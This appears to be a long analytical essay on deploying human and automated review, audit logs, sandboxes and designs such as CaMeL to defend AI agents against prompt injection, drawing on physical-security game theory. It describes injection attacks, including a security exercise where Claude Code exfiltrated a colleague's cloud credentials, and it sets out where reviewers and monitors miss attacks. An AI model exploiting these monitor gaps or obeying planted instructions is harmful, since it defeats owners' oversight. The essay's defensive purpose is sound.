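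Switching a system on and off on different days would be more informative, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at an airport and possibly unethical. They judge the evidence for ARMOR strong enough to prefer it to the old rotation or to uniform random schedules. That judgment seems fair for the old rotation, which was predictable and ignored the value of the targets. They also note that nobody had measured deterrence, or costs such as extra congestion at the checkpoints.

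They contrast physical security with fraud detection, where fraud is frequent, companies can often establish afterwards which alarms were correct, and several detectors can run on the same data at once. Agent monitoring resembles fraud detection in most of these respects. An owner can plant harmless test instructions in the agent's inbox, or replay a recorded week of actions under two review policies and count what each would have caught. A failed test puts nobody in danger. A replay would show whether one policy beats another against the same attacks, a comparison the airport police never had the chance to make, but it can't show how a real attacker would change course after learning the policy.

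### What the benefit estimates count

Researchers at CREATE, a homeland security research centre at the University of Southern California, have put a dollar value on three of the systems. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, report these figures in 2017 dollars:

| System | Cost | Median net benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
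| IRIS | $1.75 million | $529.8 million | $303.70 |
| PROTECT | $0.71 million | $35.5 million | $51.00 |
| ARMOR | $1.06 million | $29.0 million | $28.40 |

CREATE helped to fund the research behind ARMOR and PROTECT, so it was partly evaluating its own work. Benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects it analysed, which is less remarkable given that the evaluators did not pick the projects at random. Maya (2019) reports in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* that for ten of them, including ARMOR and PROTECT, Coast Guard staff had rated candidates by likely impact and chance of adoption.

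In Maya's breakdown of the ARMOR estimate, $3.03 million of the $3.18 million annual benefit, or 95%, comes from using two teams instead of four. Four teams cost the airport about $5.4 million a year at regular pay, and two cost half as much. The saving also includes some overtime. The rest of the benefit is the assumed value of additional drug and weapon seizures. The estimate includes nothing for attacks prevented, since it assumes that two teams with ARMOR provide the same security as four without it. If the airport had kept all four teams, the remaining benefits would have been $1.45 million over ten years, not much more than the program's cost.

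The halving is hard to reconcile with Taylor and colleagues' account, in which the airport went from one checkpoint a day to several because its budget had grown. Both could be true if the four teams are what the police would have needed to get the same protection without ARMOR. In that case, the saving is an estimate from the model rather than a cut in the airport's spending. Maya does not explain the figure, but it matches the earlier calculation in which three well-scheduled dog teams outperformed six on a uniform random schedule. That calculation assumed the model's payoffs were correct.

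Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, examine the airport patrols and the assignment of air marshals to international flights. They too find large net benefits for both. They argue that "given the rationality assumption," an analyst can value a relative improvement in security without knowing how secure the system was before. The assumption is presumably that the agency was already spending sensibly, so its spending indicates what the security is worth. If an agency pays $1 million for protection, a program that provides 10% more protection for the same money would be worth roughly $100,000.

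The method is reasonable when the agency has good reasons for its budget. But if the guards provide much less benefit than they cost, the method overstates the value of scheduling them better. The largest estimate in the table is for air marshals, the guards whose value other researchers doubt most.

### The value of the guards

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, estimate that air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year, including $250 million in seats that airlines must give them. They ask how often terrorists would have to attempt another hijacking like those of September 11, 2001 to justify that cost.

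In Stewart and Mueller's model, other defences already stop 93% of such attempts. They assume that each of 11 measures before boarding stops one attempt in ten, that a locked cockpit door stops three quarters of those that remain, and that passengers, crew and other police officers on board stop a few more. Marshals fly on perhaps 5% of flights, but Stewart and Mueller use 10% in case the service picks risky flights well. At that rate, marshals stop an additional share of just under 1% of all attempts.

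If the reduction is rounded up to one percentage point and an attack costs $50 billion, the marshals would pay for themselves only if there were 2.4 attempts a year that would succeed without any of these defences. If the marshals cut the risk by two percentage points and an attack cost $100 billion, the break-even rate would still be one such attempt every 20 months. A second barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year and pay for itself with one attempt every 200 years. In Vox, Mueller estimates that the marshals return less than ten cents in benefits for every dollar spent.

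These results depend on rough probabilities, and Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that the defences may not work independently of one another. They consider only hijackings, while marshals can also respond to other threats and move quickly to flights that suddenly look dangerous. Deterrence is the largest uncertainty. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reported that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had no data on how well marshals deterred attacks, even though officials described deterrence as one of their main contributions. TSA later studied how attackers shift to other targets when security changes, but GAO's summary gives no estimate of the effect, so neither side can settle the argument. Still, the marshals do badly under nearly all of the wide range of assumptions that Stewart and Mueller try.

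Their finding is consistent with the high value placed on IRIS, because they evaluated the marshals themselves and IRIS only schedules them. As an illustration, if better scheduling doubled the chance of having a marshal on the attacked flight from 5% to 10%, it would stop another 0.33% of attempts in Stewart and Mueller's model. With one attempt every ten years and a loss of $50 billion, the improvement would be worth about $17 million a year, far more than the $1.75 million that IRIS cost in total. Even with this improvement, the whole service would be worth only about $33 million a year and would still cost $1.2 billion.

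A company with an AI agent can make the same mistake with reviewers. A program that assigns reviews more efficiently may save many times its small cost, even if the reviewers' salaries exceed any loss they are likely to prevent. The company needs to estimate the value of the program and the value of the reviewers separately, starting with how much harm would get through if nobody reviewed anything and the other defences stayed in place.

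Stewart and Mueller also question whether real attackers behave like the opponent that security games assume. They cite interviews and court records that portray many Islamist militants in Spain and Britain as poor planners who made mistakes and learned little. In their view, the choice of target in many terrorist plots is close to random from the defender's standpoint. Most of the text planted on the web consists of copied injections, which suggests a similar population, with a few careful attackers among many careless ones. Against the careless ones, data on what they usually attack helps a defender more than a model of what a clever opponent would do next.

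### Which systems remain in use

Maya counts ARMOR as in use from 2008 to 2017, a long time for research software. The airport police paid for an upgraded version by the company Avata, which replaced the original in 2014. The estimate for PROTECT covers six years of past use and four years of expected use, so part of the estimated benefit was a forecast. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) describes testing in New York and the service's responsibility for 361 ports, but does not show that PROTECT was used at most of them. None of these documents confirms that ARMOR or PROTECT is still running in 2026.

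The air marshals still fly, with a budget of $735 million in 2023 according to GAO. It is less clear whether IRIS still schedules them. A provision of US law reproduced by CustomsMobile directs the Transportation Security Administration to try to acquire automated tools for scheduling marshals according to current risk. Congress would have had little reason to ask for this if IRIS was already scheduling marshals for all flights, although IRIS may have continued to handle international flights. The developers of PAWS have worked to build its predictions into SMART, a program that many parks already use to record their patrols.

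## How reliably review and logs detect injected actions

The five-tool calculation assumed that a reviewer who opens a malicious action always recognises it. In practice, reviewers miss some attacks, and so do the programs that can replace them. An owner can choose any level of coverage that the reviewers have time for, but has to measure effectiveness, because it depends on who or what does the checking.

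### Reviewers who miss three attacks in ten

Suppose the office agent's reviewer still checks two of the five actions in each task but catches only 70% of the attacks among those it checks. The average loss from an attack on a tool with loss v and coverage c is then v(1 − 0.7c), and the two checks are equivalent to 1.4 perfect ones. The owner can raise coverage tool by tool as before, but runs out of checks before reaching file edits. Payments, the shell and email share the checks, so 3 − k(1/10 + 1/8 + 1/6) = 1.4, where k is the average loss from an attack on any of the three. This gives k ≈ 4.09.

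| Reviewers catch | Payment | Shell | Email | File edit | Calendar | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of attacks | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0 | 3.12 |
| 70% of attacks | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.09 |

File edits are no longer checked because an unchecked attack there causes a loss of 4, slightly less than the attacker can now get elsewhere. An owner who wrongly believed the reviewers were perfect and kept the coverage in the first row would lose 5.18 on average from an attack on payments.

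Increasing review to 2.86 checks per task brings the worst case back to 3.12. At about 2.96 checks, the reviewer opens every payment but still misses three attacks in ten, so further checks leave the worst case at 3.00 unless a second person reads the same payments.

### What people catch

The largest body of data on people reviewing an agent comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since a careful reader would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic suspects *approval fatigue*, in which people who face a stream of requests stop reading them. It points out that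 users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

To measure what reviewers miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once per session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

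With reviewers like these, careful allocation hardly helps the office agent's owner. The best policy is to review every payment, which lowers the worst case from 10 to 8.64, and the second check adds nothing. The testers probably caught less than a motivated employee would, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was preparing to replace manual approval with an automated check.

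People caught more in two smaller experiments. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people wrote small Python functions with a coding agent that sometimes produced subtly wrong code. The faulty code passed the automatic tests, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%), spending 10.8 minutes on average when they succeeded and 5.8 when they failed. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an owner can't learn how effective reviewers are by asking them.

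In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Another 44 participants had help from a model that allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

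That second result counts against fatigue as the main explanation. The model had removed nearly half of the requests, and people should have refused most of the rest, yet they did no better. Some of the seven actions looked helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved. Some participants may have wanted the call, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. But a reviewer who judges an action by whether it seems useful will also approve an injected payment that resembles ordinary business.

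None of these experiments tested whether people recognise actions caused by a planted instruction among a company's own payments or emails. Still, the 70% in the worked example looks optimistic compared with results of 14%, 39% and 60%.

### Repetition and rarity

Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human authors' code in those projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who began approving more also commented less. However, better code would also need fewer comments, and the study did not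 measure code quality.

Habituation can also set in within minutes. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes an experiment in which the time people paid attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

Some users turn off approval requests. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. An owner who requires approval for every action may therefore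 get much lower coverage than the policy states.

Experienced users still supervise their agents to some extent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Interrupting works against a long task that is going wrong, but an injected payment is a single call that finishes before anyone can step in.

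Attacks are also rare, and people miss rare things more often. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and usually study it by asking people to find an object in a picture. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In such experiments, making the target rarer can raise the share of targets missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. People can still tell a target from its surroundings about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. This shift was not reliably smaller for radiologists and airport screeners than for novices. Feedback after every picture made it larger, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that nothing was there.

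The size of the effect for someone reviewing agent actions is uncertain. Most of the experiments put a target in 2% to 5% of pictures, and a reviewer would see injections far less often than that. But reading a payment request is not much like searching a picture, and the smaller studies reported larger effects, which may reflect selective publication.

Airports counter the problem by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on students searching for a letter T among Ls. Adding known targets to the sequence helped them find more of the real ones without noticeably more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared among the added targets. Testing reviewers with fake invoices would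 therefore probably not help them notice a shell command that copies out passwords.

Tests may also need to be frequent. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task separated the two. The second figure comes from six people.

Every test also displaces a real check. If one review in six is a test, roughly the proportion in one of Becker's experiments, effectiveness has to rise from 70% to more than 84% before the reviewer catches more real attacks than without tests. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. But tests also let the owner estimate effectiveness. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 test attacks, the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably between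 61% and 79%.

### When an extra review weakens the others

A reviewer who has more actions to check has less time for each and is more likely to approve them out of habit. The standard model leaves this out. It treats effectiveness as a constant, so extra coverage can never do harm. Suppose instead that effectiveness is 1.1 − 0.2m, where m is the number of checks the reviewer makes per task. Effectiveness then falls from 90% with one check to 50% with three. This rule is invented, but the drop is proportionally smaller than the one Anthropic's testers showed within a single session.

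| Checks per task | Worst case if effectiveness stays at 0.7 | Effectiveness if it falls | Worst case if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.87 | 0.9 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 4.09 | 0.7 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.3 | 7.00 |

With three checks per task, the reviewer can open every payment but lets half of the malicious ones through, and the owner does better with two checks. The best workload under this rule is about 2.45 checks per task, with a worst case of 3.90, even if the reviewer has time for four.

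To find this point, an owner can divide the checks as usual for each possible workload, using the review effectiveness expected at that workload, and then choose the workload with the smallest worst-case loss. This works if fatigue depends on the total number of reviews. If reviewers instead grow used to one kind of request, their effectiveness will drop most for payments, which they see most often, and beyond some point reviewing more payments will catch fewer attacks.

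In Ting Yan's experiment, cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 brought no improvement, which is a reason to test such a curve before relying on it. If a reviewer spends twice as long on each action and so checks half as many, the extra time improves detection overall only if each review becomes more than twice as effective.

### Error rates of automated monitors

A program can check every action without tiring. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides which calls to block. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and the rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's comparable reviewer for its coding agent, Codex.

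Other programs look for injections in what the agent reads. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on web pages, mostly with injections that a working browser agent had encountered. They paired each page with a clean copy, so the miss rates below can be calculated from the accuracy and false alarm rates they report.

| Check | What it had to catch | Missed | False alarms |
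|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's monitor | 52 real actions beyond the user's request | 17% | 0.4% of real actions |
| Claude Code's monitor | 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | 0.4% of real actions |
| Codex's reviewer | Synthetic injections, three categories | 0.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Codex's reviewer | Synthetic injections, all categories | 9.8% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
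| GPT-6 Astra | Injections in web pages | 3–4% | 14–15% of clean pages |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Injections in web pages | 20–23% | 4–5% of clean pages |
| Small detector trained for the task | Injections in web pages | 2–8% | 1–7% of clean pages |

The small detector had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. The laboratories measured their own monitors, largely on attacks they had generated. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions.

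Anthropic also commissioned an outside evaluation with 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times. Attacks on Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no restrictions and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of 69%. That reduction is far below the 99.3% detection rate in OpenAI's best categories, even though Codex's sandbox contributed to it. OpenAI has since released a new version. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the result is weak evidence about the monitor. Attackers also succeed more often when they keep revising an injection against a particular detector than when they use any fixed set of attacks.

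If a monitor catches 89% of attacks through every tool, it cuts each potential loss to 11%. The office agent's worst case falls from 10 to 1.10 before any human review. The best way to divide human checks among the tools stays the same, because all the losses shrink by the same factor.

The human checks may then add very little. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The calculation for the thousand-action day assumed that people and programs miss attacks independently, but here they tended to miss the same ones.

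Human review could help more when the reviewer knows something the monitor does not. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. The person who gave the instruction knows what it was meant to cover, so the owner should check an unusual payment with the employee who ordered the goods rather than with a general reviewer, who sees only the same request as the monitor.

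### What a false alarm costs

Claude Code's monitor works in two stages. A fast filter wrongly stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of the stopped actions reduces this to 0.4%, but it also clears some harmful ones, raising the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. If the office agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person has to clear every false alarm, false alarms would take up 85 of the 110 daily human reviews with the fast filter alone, and four reviews with both stages.

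A false alarm does less harm if the refusal goes back to the agent, which can try a safer way to do the task. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical set of 10,000 Codex actions, in which 720 went to the reviewer and it refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Anthropic brings in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, which also limits how long a hijacked agent can keep trying.

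Detectors that read incoming text raise far more alarms because agents read so much. If an agent reads 10,000 items a day, a detector with a 1.35% false alarm rate, the lowest Chen and colleagues report for their trained detector, would flag about 135 clean items daily. GPT-6 Astra would flag about 1,400. At the GitHub rate, the agent would meet a hidden attack only about once a year. Nobody could investigate every alarm, and blocking the flagged items would cut the agent off from much of its work. Claude Code instead adds a warning to the suspicious text before the agent reads it, which does almost no harm when the alarm is false.

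The flags can also help decide which actions a person reviews. If each task involves one page, a detector that flags 94% of injected pages and 7.4% of clean ones would let the reviewer see most of the attacks while opening about one harmless action in 14. The advantage shrinks when tasks include more pages. With 20 clean pages in a task, that detector has a 79% chance of flagging at least one. At a false alarm rate of 1.35%, the chance is 24%.

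False alarms also affect whether people keep a defence running. When OpenAI trained an agent to review code, it chose to let the agent miss more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a check that raises too many.

### Finding and undoing harm afterwards

If an audit of the log finds an attack with probability a, and the company can then undo a fraction r of the loss v, the expected loss is v(1 − ar). The probability a is again coverage multiplied by effectiveness. An auditor who reads a fifth of the log and recognises 70% of the attacks in that fifth finds only 14% of all the attacks in the log.

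Suppose a program reads the office agent's whole log, a person follows up its flags, and together they find 80% of attacks. If backups can undo 90% of the damage from a bad file edit, the expected loss from an edit falls from 4 to 1.12. When a customer list is sent to a stranger, none of the damage can be undone (r = 0), so the expected loss stays at 6 even if the audit finds every theft. Anthropic's scale for grading harm by agents has a similar range, from overwriting a scratch file at 0 to leaking a company's entire source code at 10.

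The owner should subtract what an audit can recover before allocating human reviews. The next table shows this calculation for two checks per task at 70% effectiveness, using invented values for r.

| Tool | Loss | Share that can be undone | Loss left after audit | Coverage without audit | Coverage with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 10 | 0.3 | 7.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Shell | 8 | 0.4 | 5.44 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
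| Email | 6 | 0 | 6.00 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| File edit | 4 | 0.9 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Calendar | 2 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case falls from 4.09 to 3.32. Email now gets more review than the shell, although an unchecked attack on the shell does more damage at first. The calculation assumes that the audit is as likely to catch an attack the reviewer missed as any other, which is too optimistic if both examine the same record in the same way.

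Delay reduces r. If the recoverable share of a stolen payment starts at 30% and halves every day, it falls below 1% after five days, so a weekly audit would often come too late. Bad file edits also get harder to undo as other work builds on them, for example after payments have gone out to an altered account number.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to review before they happen. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Claude models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. However, a model did the classifying, and almost half of the sample was software development. An agent that answers customers all day would have a much higher share. Claude Code's monitor already skips edits inside the user's project, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control.

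### What a log must record

An auditor who finds a fraudulent payment needs to know which text caused it. A list of the agent's calls is not enough, because it shows the account number but not where the agent got it. Claude Code's monitor has this gap by design. Anthropic withholds tool results from the monitor so that planted text cannot influence it, and accepts that the monitor then can't tell whether the agent found a value somewhere or made it up. The log should keep what the monitor leaves out:

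- every action with its full arguments, time and result, and the user and task it belonged to;
- everything the agent read before the action, exactly as the model received it, including text that people cannot see on the page;
- the origin of each piece of text, such as the sender, web address or file version, with a saved copy in case someone later changes the original;
- any outside text that the agent saved to a file or to its memory, with a link to the source;
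- each monitoring decision, including the coverage in force, the random draw, what the reviewer saw, and how long the reviewer took to answer.

The last item lets the owner check whether the software kept to the stated odds and whether reviewers have begun to approve actions within a second or two. The log also needs protection, because it collects confidential text from every part of the company. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex keeps its review transcripts in a folder on the user's computer by default, so the owner would have to copy them to the separate system that holds the other monitoring records.

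Long records are hard to search even when they are complete. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for programs that search long agent runs for important choices the user never saw and point to the evidence for them. To trace the fraudulent payment, the auditor would search for the first appearance of the account number and might find it in an attachment to a supplier's email. The auditor would then search for every other task in which an agent read that attachment, because the same instruction might have worked there too.

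## Sandboxes and fixed restrictions as alternatives to random checks

The expected loss from an attack is v(1 − d), where d is the probability of detecting the attack and v is the damage it does if undetected. Reviews raise d, while a sandbox lowers v by limiting what the attack can destroy or steal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do.

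Random checks and a sandbox can reduce the average loss by the same amount. If random checks detect an attack through the shell with 75% probability, the office agent's owner loses 2 on average instead of 8. A sandbox that limits the loss from every such attack to 2 gives the same average, but with random checks one attack in four still causes the full loss of 8. An owner who could not absorb a loss of 8 should prefer the sandbox.

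### The office agent with a sandboxed shell

Suppose the owner puts the shell in a sandbox that has no network connection and holds only copies of the files a task needs. A malicious command can still damage those copies, so the loss falls only from 8 to 2. As in the original example, the reviewer checks two of the five actions in each task and catches every attack among them.

Payments, email and file edits are now the attacker's most valuable targets. If those three shared both checks, the attacker's best payoff from them would fall to 1.94. That is slightly less than the 2 available from the shell or the calendar, so those two tools need a little coverage as well. Spreading the checks across all five tools gives 5 − k(1/10 + 1/6 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 2, so the attacker's best payoff, k, is about 1.98.

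| | Payment | Shell | Email | File edit | Calendar | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a sandbox | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0 | 3.12 |
| With a sandboxed shell | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

Nearly all the review that the shell used to need goes to the other three tools, and file edits gain the most. Without a sandbox, the reviewer would need about 2.74 checks per task instead of two to reach the same worst case. A perfect sandbox, with no loss from the shell, would lower the worst case only to 1.97, so the owner has little reason to keep tightening the sandbox.

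How much a sandbox helps depends on what else the attacker can reach. With reviewers who catch 70% of attacks, the sandbox lowers the worst case from 4.09 to 3.10. With reviewers who catch only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the worst case stays at 8.64 because it comes from attacks on payments, which a sandbox cannot contain.

Some coding agents already have such a sandbox. Anthropic built one for Claude Code using the operating system's isolation features. A sandboxed command can read files but can write only in the project's folder, and it has no network access by default. With it, permission requests fell by 84%, so a user who spent the same total time reviewing requests could give each one about six times as long. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops, and a malicious command could still delete the project's own files. A process outside the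 sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command, so a user who approves an exception without reading it gives up the protection.

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code as part of a security exercise. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for would not have flagged the theft, because the colleague had entered the instruction. Blocking the network request or access to the credentials file would have stopped it.

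### CaMeL: planning before reading

Other defences remove options from the agent. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose an employee asks the office agent to send the minutes of a meeting to a client, whose address is in the client's latest email. Based on the description that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL would proceed as follows:

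1. A *planner*, a language model that sees only the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, writes a short program. It fetches the client's email, extracts the address and sends the minutes there.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planner never sees what they return.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second, *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an address.
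4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

If the email contains a planted instruction to send out the customer list, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The attacker can at most make that model return a false address for the minutes. The policy is meant to catch this, but the true address also comes from an outside email, so a policy strict enough to refuse the false address will refuse the true one too, and the employee will have to send the minutes by hand.

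### What CaMeL costs in lost function

AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for these defences, has 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, team chat and office work, with attacks planted in what the agent reads. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. With the policies off, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with another, and five of 622 attacks succeeded.

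The policies therefore prevented nearly half of the useful work and stopped less than 1% of the attacks. The estimate is rough, since the margin of error on the 37.5% is about 27 percentage points. It also understates how much the policies help against an attacker who adapts, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. An attacker who knew that the plan could not change would concentrate on corrupting the values that go into it.

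Planning in advance can itself reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from tasks where the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. Better models write plans that anticipate more of these cases, so the reduction may keep shrinking.

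CaMeL prevents the most useful work when no plan can anticipate the next step. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it goes and follow a helpful instruction from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Three commercial models completed 52% to 60% of these tasks without a defence. With CaMeL they completed none, though no attack succeeded either. The main comparison used older models, but the fixed plan is an obstacle as well as the models' skill. Li and colleagues count only six tasks of this kind among AgentDojo's 97. An owner could estimate how many tasks CaMeL would prevent by counting, in a week of the agent's past tasks, those with a next step that depended on something the agent read.

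An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is a hard case because it normally decides each click from what it has just seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives for what might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

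Some newer versions recover part of the lost function. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can declare, before the agent reads any outside data, that a particular piece of it may be used in a sensitive action. For instance, if an employee asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the plan can allow the account number in that file to reach the payment tool. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

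Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the whole plan before it runs. For example, an owner could require an approval step before any payment. If a plan breaks the rule, the software shows the planner an example of the violation, and the planner tries again. This catches a forbidden last step before the agent has worked for an hour on the earlier ones.

### Simpler restrictions

CaMeL is an elaborate version of an older idea. The principle behind it is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states this principle and describes six ways to build agents that follow it to some degree.

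| Pattern | What the design fixes | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent chooses from a list of prepared actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent chooses its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document wrongly classified |
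| Dual model | The planner refers to outside text by name, and a model without tools reads it | Corrupt the value that model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before a model writes the answer | Influence the answer through retrieved data |

The designs near the top of the table suit narrow jobs. A customer-service bot that only sends people links to their orders or password settings loses little by choosing from a fixed list. An assistant that searches files would lose most of its value, because somebody would have to program every kind of search in advance. Map-reduce would fit the office agent's invoice search. A model reads each file separately and answers whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can be wrongly included but cannot affect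 how any other file is treated.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply because it depends only on what an agent can do. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval. A session may switch from one pair to another. For example, an agent could research a supplier on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files.

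The rule targets the worst outcomes, but smaller ones remain possible. An agent that reads the web and company files but sends nothing can still give its user a false summary. Meta also says that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves a request without checking it.

Restrictions do not always disrupt ordinary work much. *LivePI* (2026) tested a defence that includes a gate with rules for sensitive resources such as wallet credentials. Over 123 ordinary tasks, the gate sent eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. A narrow rule causes little disruption when, as in this test, few calls touch anything sensitive.

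### When a fixed rule beats random checks

Defenders randomize because they have too few guards to cover every target. A rule enforced by software applies to every shell command, however many the agent runs. If the rule protects a target completely, the defender gains nothing from random checks on it.

Fixed restrictions also depend less on secrecy than random checks do. An attacker who learns that reviewers check half the payments may reasonably attempt one, but finding out that the shell has no network connection only rules out that route. A fixed restriction also holds on every attempt, whereas someone who can keep trying will eventually get past partial coverage.

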